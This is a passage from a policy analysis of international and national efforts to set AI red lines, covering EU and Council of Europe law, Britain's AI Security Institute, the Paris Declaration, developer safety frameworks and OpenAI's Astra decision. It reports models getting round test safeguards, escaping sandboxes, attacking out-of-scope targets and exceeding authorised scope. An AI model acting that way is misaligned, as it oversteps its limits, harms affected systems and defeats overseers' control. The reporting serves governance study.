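The Article 5 bans also apply only when someone sells a system, puts it into service or uses it, so a model that escaped during training would normally fall outside them. China's rules for public AI services have much the same gap.

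### Brussels abroad

The clearest sign of EU support for international rules on frontier models is Ursula von der Leyen's signature on the Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026. The list published by the office of the President of Finland also includes leaders from eight of the 27 member states, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands but not France or Italy. By signing, von der Leyen agreed that UN members should explore a new institution, but she did not endorse a prohibition.

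Two months later, however, no EU institution signed the Paris Declaration. This may reflect the format more than the Commission's views, since the French president convened the meeting behind it himself. Libnanews reported that the declaration remained open to new supporters. Still, it is strange that the body responsible for the AI Act did not sign a text on how developers should evaluate and interrupt their models.

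Neither the Commission nor the European Parliament appears to have taken a formal position on the Global Call's request for an agreement on red lines. Von der Leyen has instead presented EU law as a model for others. When the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, she wrote that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", according to Eunews. This was an exaggeration, because countries that join the convention do not have to adopt any of the Act's bans.

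### A binding treaty without a red line

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI is the closest thing to a binding international agreement on red lines. Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for "certain uses" of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

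This requires states only to consider a ban. Each state decides which uses are incompatible, and even for those it may choose "other appropriate measures" instead. For example, three governments could assess AI surveillance of public squares and all comply, even if one prohibited it, another required a warrant and the third found nothing wrong with it. The clause also refers only to uses, so states have no specific duty to consider banning a behaviour such as self-replication.

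The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state can choose to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies, as Norway has, or to address the risks by other means, as Ukraine has. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, so ratification probably created few new obligations for companies that sell there.

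Enforcement rests mainly with the parties. Each must set up an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party can leave with about three months' notice.

The treaty is also not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, listed 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members including the United Kingdom, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Council of Europe received the ratification on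 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Once the fifth has ratified, three months must pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the Dutch list was complete, the earliest possible date was 1 February 2027, after the Global Call's deadline.

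Campaigners could still use the convention as a base for red lines. Its drafters called it a framework that states may supplement with further instruments on specific issues, so a group of parties could add a protocol prohibiting particular uses. Amending the main text would be harder, because every party has to accept the change. Bringing in China would be harder still, because states that did not help draft the treaty can join only by invitation after it enters into force, and every existing party has to consent.

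### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain hosted the first AI summit and co-chaired the second, but it declined to sign the Paris statement of February 2025. A government spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical detail and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Britain's objection was therefore partly that the statement was too weak, whereas the American vice president had warned in Paris against excessive regulation.

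Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, cited the change as one sign that governments were moving away from the Bletchley agenda towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. This is partly right, but the institute continued to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities under its new name, and it is now one of the main reasons Britain's prime minister is worried.

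The institute has no legal power to stop a release, and no British law requires developers to let it test their models. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) published *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, calling for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Such a law would bring Britain closer to the EU's approach, although it might not ban anything outright.

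### The plan for the G20

Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026. He made his own proposal to the UN General Assembly a day after the Finnish and Norwegian call was published, though he was not among the call's original signatories. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* quotes him promising to put AI "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". He wanted governments to gain the transparency and access they needed to prepare for risks and make sure AI development was safe.

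Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in a divided world. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups, which agreed on principles for each country to implement on its own. Applied to AI, this method would produce common standards that are only as strong as each country's laws. It might suit the Trump administration, which wants countries to write their own rules, though Trump has objected even to milder forms of global governance.

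The plan became more urgent on 30 November, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* gives two of the reasons for this view. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which has brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer. Current safety techniques also have significant limitations, and the institute knew of no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

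Burnham also set out four principles for his planned agreement. Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul* lists them as human control, independent verification, openness about the risks, and finding ways to gain the benefits of AI without ignoring the dangers.

Human control could become a red line if the G20 defined it precisely, for instance by prohibiting any system that its operators cannot shut down. The current principle rules out so little that China and many Western governments can endorse it. Independent verification is more demanding. Chinese regulators prefer to run assessments themselves, and Trump has said he does not want closer cooperation while the United States leads.

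The G20's main advantage is that the United States, China, the EU and Britain are all members, but it works by consensus and its communiqués are not legally binding. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline, and Burnham himself said that the world could not wait that long. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to speak to OpenAI's. A company can change its conduct faster than the G20 can agree on a text, but any commitments he secured from companies would be voluntary.

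### Whether to start with law or with evidence

The best argument for starting with domestic law is that a government can enforce it without waiting for the United States or China. For example, the two new bans in the July regulation apply less than seven months after EU negotiators agreed on them on 7 May 2026. The Global Call, by comparison, gave governments fifteen months to reach an agreement that might not be binding.

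Writing legislation also requires settling definitions. To ban non-consensual intimate images, EU legislators had to decide what counts as realistic, how a system can collect proof of consent, and whether the ban covers changing only the background of an existing picture. They excluded cartoons and allowed medical uses. Defining the terms of an international ban on self-replicating systems would be equally tedious, but it would be easier for negotiators if a parliament had already done some of the work.

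The EU also has serious powers to check compliance. For AI systems it supervises directly, the Commission's AI Office can order a company to grant access, and it can inspect the company's premises and question its staff. If the company resists, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. International inspectors would need similar powers. But the Office may enter only premises "located in the Union", and most frontier developers train their models elsewhere.

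The main weakness of this approach is that legislators tend to act after they have seen the harm. "Nudification" apps were already widespread when the EU banned them. A late ban still protects people from such apps, but waiting for evidence of harm might mean acting too late to prevent an engineered epidemic.

Britain's approach is better suited to dangers that nobody has yet seen outside a laboratory. Legislators cannot sensibly ban a behaviour until someone can describe and measure it, and a government with its own evaluators does not have to rely on what companies or campaigners tell it. Testing is also easier to share with countries that reject common rules. Burnham told the General Assembly that the institute worked closely with the United States and the leading laboratories. In late November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for more international cooperation on testing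 new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

A test result does not oblige anyone to act. If the institute found that a model could copy itself and resist shutdown, it could warn the developer and the prime minister, but the developer could still lawfully release the model. Supporters of testing first can reasonably say that the evidence is still uncertain, and the institute says so too. However, the institute has found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. If that does not justify a legal limit, it is hard to say what finding would, and the British government has not named one.

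## The states that want an international institution

Finland and Norway want governments to go beyond domestic law and consider a new international institution. Most of the governments behind their appeal of 21 September 2026, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", are middle powers, states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in building frontier AI. Seven weeks later, several of these governments signed a declaration in Paris with some AI developers.

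### The Call for Control

The signatories start from recent incidents in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
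- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

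The first request is for mandatory testing. Someone other than the company would have to require it, and the signatories do not say who.

The list published by the Finnish president's office has 22 names but covers 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the states are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The original list included no Latin American government and no permanent member of the Security Council. The appeal stayed open to other leaders, and reports differ on whether France has since joined.

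### Meeting at a threshold

A threshold that triggers a meeting of states is different from a red line, which prohibits developers from crossing it. Suppose governments set the threshold at the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help, and an evaluator finds that a new model can do this. The institution would call a meeting, where the states might agree to strengthen their defences, ask the developer to delay the release, or fail to agree on anything. Until they decided, the developer could carry on unless its own country's law stopped it. Under a red line at the same point, the developer would have to stop without waiting for a meeting.

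Convening lets governments see the evidence about a new system before they agree on how to treat it, and a state that would never accept a ban might accept an invitation to talk. The main drawback is delay. Even OpenAI needed weeks to establish that its own model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical level. Diplomats would start talking only after a finding like that, when the model already existed and other developers might be close behind.

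Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by it. The atomic agency's inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report violations to the Security Council. But the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons comes from a separate treaty, which entered into force in 1970, 13 years after the agency opened. Supporters of the appeal can take some encouragement from this, since it suggests that states can build an inspectorate before they agree on what to prohibit. Trained AI models would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, however. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, whereas anyone with access to a model's files can copy them. Large data centres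 are easier to find, so an AI inspectorate would probably have to start there.

Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Like the Council of Europe's convention, it could leave specific limits to later protocols. The UN's 1992 climate convention worked this way. Its first binding emissions targets came in a 1997 protocol, which the United States never ratified. An AI convention could likewise provide a legal basis for red lines without setting any itself, and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, could still stay out of the protocol that set them.

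### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads, researchers and other experts in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also known as the Paris Declaration. According to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories saw the Finnish and Norwegian appeal as part of the groundwork for their own.

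Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The copy on Government.nl, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The Prime Minister's office noted that the statement was open to new endorsements and "being updated", so the three states may have signed late. But ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists all three among those who attended, and Dutch officials might have mistaken attendance for a signature. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott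 Bessent, also took part, but the United States is on neither list.

The commitments cover four main subjects. On evaluation, the signatories promised a common framework for assessing frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. Shared standards could be useful because each developer now defines and reports dangerous capabilities in its own way. However, developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy without changing what it does.

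The signatories supported rapid alerts about incidents and a shared way of classifying accidents, including cases where developers lose control of a system. They went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Paris wording is a retreat from September, when five of the six states on the Canadian list asked the UN to explore an institution that could enable verification.

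The developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including those used internally, but did not say what would oblige them to shut one down. The promise covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. But they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models, and they set no rule for when a developer should withhold one.

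Policymakers recognised that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They did not say whether a developer should pay for any harm its model causes or only for harm caused by carelessness. The two rules would give developers very different incentives, because a developer that followed normal industry practice might owe nothing under the second.

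The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration, which has no timetable or sanctions, lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to the declaration's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews. If they do, they might reach different decisions about the same model even with a common evaluation framework.

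The declaration's firmest wording is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on which standards, if any, those authorities have adopted.

### What middle powers prohibit at home

Most of the states that want an international institution have adopted few rules that bind AI developers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Britain, France, Japan, Kenya, Peru and Taiwan. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official sources for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities (including the detection of breaches), and serious incident reporting. They included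 laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, recorded where they found nothing, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

The paper identifies 101 relevant instruments. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, for example, six were binding, and at most two required the company that built a model to test it, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that could evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on the results.

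Schwab and colleagues also concluded that national prohibitions offer little basis for an international agreement on red lines. They counted 127 prohibitions, but few dealt with loss of control or with help for people making weapons of mass destruction. Prohibitions on what someone does with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. This matters because an evaluator can check a model's capabilities before release, whereas a ban on a use can generally be enforced only after someone breaks it. For 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions, the rules included no way to detect a breach.

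Where jurisdictions did address loss of control, they described it in ways that are hard to combine:

- In the United Arab Emirates, ethics texts rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- New South Wales, an Australian state, has an assessment framework for its agencies that covers limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions by autonomous systems.
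- Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has an obligation not to proceed in certain circumstances.

These measures apply to different people at different stages, so a negotiator could not produce a common rule by choosing the strictest one. For example, the Indian guideline could permit a system to copy itself after a person approves, while a limit on self-replication might forbid this even with approval.

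Only eight of the 20 jurisdictions were on the original list for the Call for Control: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. The Call's signatories want mandatory testing before release, but among these eight, only the EU, and Germany through EU law, legally requires frontier developers to evaluate their models. Singapore has published detailed but voluntary testing methods. Kenya has a demanding bill that its parliament has not passed. South Africa had no relevant provision after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April.

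The researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU come out ahead. They left out defence and national security, so they would have missed a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. They also recorded what the texts require rather than what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies read a ministry's guidance as "obey", so Japan's rules may be stronger than they look. One of the researchers works for The Future Society, another organiser of the Global Call, but the study's finding on red lines does little to help that campaign.

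### Influence without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues describe the argument of Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power strategy. He thinks these governments are pursuing the wrong goal, and that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people deploy AI within their borders. He argues that no international text can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and enforcing it against American developers is politically risky.

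He is right that a treaty among the signatories could not stop a company from training a model in California. But most frontier developers want to sell their models abroad, and a government can set conditions for access to its market. How far those conditions spread depends on what they require. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that strict documentation rules need not change anything elsewhere, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. They also report the argument that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive. If so, a red line on behaviour should spread further than a reporting duty, because a developer would have to change the model to comply. The developer could also decide not to sell in that market. A small country could do little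 about that, but losing access to the EU, Canada and Australia together would cost a company far more than losing one small market.

Expertise also gives these states some influence. Japan and Canada have their own counterparts to Britain's AI Security Institute. If the three governments pooled their findings, they would depend less on a developer's own account of a model. They would also need that knowledge to run the institution that Finland and Norway want. Schwab and colleagues doubt that middle powers acting individually can write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but think they can build the machinery such treaties would need. They also argue that governments can close many gaps in their own laws before anyone agrees on which capabilities to prohibit.

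Some researchers want middle powers to stop relying on other countries' models. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) promoted a plan, written by Yoshua Bengio and others, for mid-sized economies to cooperate on developing advanced AI. Governments that owned a frontier model could apply a red line to it directly and would have more to offer in negotiations with Washington and Beijing. But they would also be competing in the AI race, so they would have reason to resist a limit that put their model at a disadvantage. Canada already has a smaller version of this conflict of interest. Shortly before signing the Paris Call, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a company that also signed.

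## Have developers kept to the thresholds they set?

Thresholds can work as red lines only if developers keep to them even when that means delaying a valuable model. Most of the companies that promised a threshold policy at Seoul have published one, but the leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold. It began releasing the model less than four weeks later, after deciding for itself that the safeguards were good enough.

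### Who has published a policy

The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 is the easiest to check. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories failed to keep it, including all three Chinese companies. They relied on METR's list, which in late 2025 showed twelve published policies and six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are borderline. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If those documents count as safety frameworks, the number of missing policies is six.

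The latest check, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and uses evidence on nine developers collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul, and two of those, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. The institute used public documents and a questionnaire, and its entry that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice rests on Anthropic's own answer. The index does not cover the other six companies on METR's list of gaps, and nobody appears to have recounted all twenty signatories since.

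A company without a framework may still test its models. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release, according to Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published any results from risk evaluations. Outsiders cannot use unpublished results to check whether a company kept to a limit.

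Many commitments in developers' safety frameworks are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the twelve published policies against risk management practices from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median for the real companies. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

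### The pledges to the White House

An earlier set of promises gives some idea of how companies treat voluntary commitments. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight pledges to the Biden administration, including to test models with simulated attacks, share information about risks and label AI-generated content. Apple joined in July 2024. The pledges contained no thresholds, so a company could keep all of them and still release a very dangerous model.

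Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight pledges into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator was whether a company limits access to its model weights to relevant staff. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and, for each indicator, gave the company one point if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and none otherwise.

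The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares information about risks, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on it.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of action, which doesn't prove that the company did nothing. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their models, and only one of the eight pledges required them to report publicly. Some low scorers also mostly use other companies' models, so a pledge to protect model weights hardly applied to them. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers used only companies' own statements and excluded leaks and press reports. Wang and colleagues blame much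 of this on the design of the pledges, since the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

### Rewriting the promise to pause

Anthropic followed its older policy in May 2025. It could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, so it launched the model with stronger protections against theft and jailbreaks. But the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic could follow the policy without holding back the model.

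Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The policy keeps only the conditional promises to delay models that could automate AI research.

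Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at the company writing in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, outsiders had mistaken the company's plans for binding promises. The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company is now "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will release models whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He also credits it with building the stronger safeguards it had promised and pushing OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

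The insider is right about the text, and openly changing a promise is better than quietly breaking it. But if a company warns in advance that it may drop a limit under competition, nobody else can rely on that limit in a race, which is most of what supporters of red lines want to prove. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, raised a related worry. With a fixed threshold, people can point to the model at which the company should have stopped. If the company makes a new argument for each model, every release may look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps growing.

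The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI, for example, has an exception for cases where a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades are therefore open to question, but anyone can check the change in Anthropic's policy by comparing the versions.

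Some revisions broadened the policies. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models, and Meta described its risks in more detail. Developers therefore examine more dangers than in 2023 but promise less about when they will stop. Frequent revisions also make compliance harder to track. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from February to July 2026 alone, so an outsider judging a decision must first find out which version applied that day.

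### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best test so far of a threshold that a company set in advance. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines Critical capabilities as those that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The cyber threshold covers exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems unaided, and planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. At this level, the framework requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

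On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and the company announced this the next day. It introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of Astra's reasoning whenever the model used tools. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

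Some of the best-known pauses that summer had a different cause. After the Hugging Face breach in July, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and said that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Many other Astra projects were also on hold until staff could move them into more secure environments, but some training and evaluation that already met the new requirements continued.

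Whether OpenAI "halted" development as its framework requires depends on how the rule is read. If all work on a Critical model must stop until the safeguards are in place, OpenAI broke the rule, because some work continued. But the text requires a halt only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that it specified them on the day of the announcement. It could also argue that the rule did not yet apply, since it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. All three readings are defensible, which is a serious flaw in a rule for such dangerous models.

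OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

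In the same post, OpenAI said that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model. Its evidence included jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further safeguards, including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse. But it did not say in the post how many harmful requests would get past all the safeguards combined, or how many would have been too many.

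AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to use an access programme called Daybreak Blue to extend them to people who defend computer systems. Accounts that seem risky have a wider range of requests refused. A monitor interrupts the task if it detects signs that the model is doing something unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then be asked to review the action before Astra continues, but for customers using OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes block legitimate work.

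A strict red line against models that can break into well-defended critical systems on their own would have barred OpenAI from releasing Astra to anyone until the company proved that the model would never do this for an attacker. Such a ban would have had a drawback, because defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first. OpenAI had begun reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers. To supporters of thresholds, Astra is a success because the company detected the danger, added protections and kept most of the benefit.

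OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", but results from Britain's AI Security Institute make this harder to accept. OpenAI based the claim on tests in which a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. With safeguards off, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September, the institute published its own tests of a pre-release version, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, in which Astra behaved worse than Sol. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two experiments measured different things, and neither shows how the released model behaves with its safeguards on.

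### When companies held back

OpenAI made a more costly decision later in September, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This may be the strongest evidence that thresholds can restrain a developer. OpenAI had already said that a model with Critical cyber skills needs protection against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. If GPT-6.1 was also Critical, which seems likely for Astra's successor, the framework required OpenAI to withhold it.

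Most of the year's other pauses had little to do with a threshold. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that OpenAI had not rated Critical. In September, OpenAI stopped a wider range of training and testing after an agent got round its internet controls. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had also judged its model Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, even though the July version of its policy has no cyber threshold.

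These companies gave up time and probably revenue. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. But much of the restraint came from accidents and managers' judgement, so no one could have predicted it from the published policies alone. OpenAI seems to agree that its thresholds were not enough, since it began rewriting its framework after the breach and the Astra finding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

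The evidence also comes mainly from two companies that reporters, regulators and safety researchers watch closely, and mostly from the companies' own announcements. A developer that crossed a threshold and carried on would have no reason to announce it. Smaller or less open developers might behave differently. The Future of Life Institute, for example, found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

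### What an outside audit could settle

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a review of the decision to release Astra, so people who trust company thresholds and people who want binding red lines can both cite the case. The outside tests show what the model can do, but not how OpenAI then decided to release it. To examine that decision, an auditor would need the version of the policy in force at the time, the unredacted results for the model and its safeguards, and the reasons OpenAI's leaders gave for going ahead.

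The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. Outside testing of one OpenAI model finished only after staff were already using it widely inside the company. OpenAI also told the institute that it has no written duty to notify any external body about dangerous capabilities. It told the White House that it was delaying Astra, but an official there described this to Axios as voluntary.

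OpenAI's recent agreements with outside evaluators could make such an audit possible if the evaluators can see the evidence behind a decision and publish any disagreement with it. They would still need a standard to judge the decision against. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state in advance what evidence would show that a company has met them. For Astra, this might have been a limit on the share of expert attackers who could get past all the safeguards within a set time. Without such a figure, two auditors could review the same evidence and disagree about whether the risk was "sufficiently" low.

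Independent auditors could start with Astra, since OpenAI has already made the decision and has the records. If they agreed that the safeguards met the Critical standard, developers could point to a verified case of a threshold working under pressure. If they found the standard too vague to apply, that would support the campaigners. Developers will find it harder to keep to a threshold when a model has crossed it, its safeguards are not ready and a rival has just released a similar model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies both leave some room to go ahead in that situation.

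## Can national laws built on developers' thresholds replace an international ban?

Three American states and the European Union now give legal force to limits that developers write for themselves. A large developer must describe how it will find and reduce severe risks, and then follow that plan. It can be fined for breaking its own rules, but it still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

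When a law relies on developers' own thresholds, legislators do not have to define a dangerous model precisely. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. It made publishing a framework compulsory and let the companies decide most of what the frameworks contain.

### California's SB 53

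Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a week after the Global Call launched, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. He described it as a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

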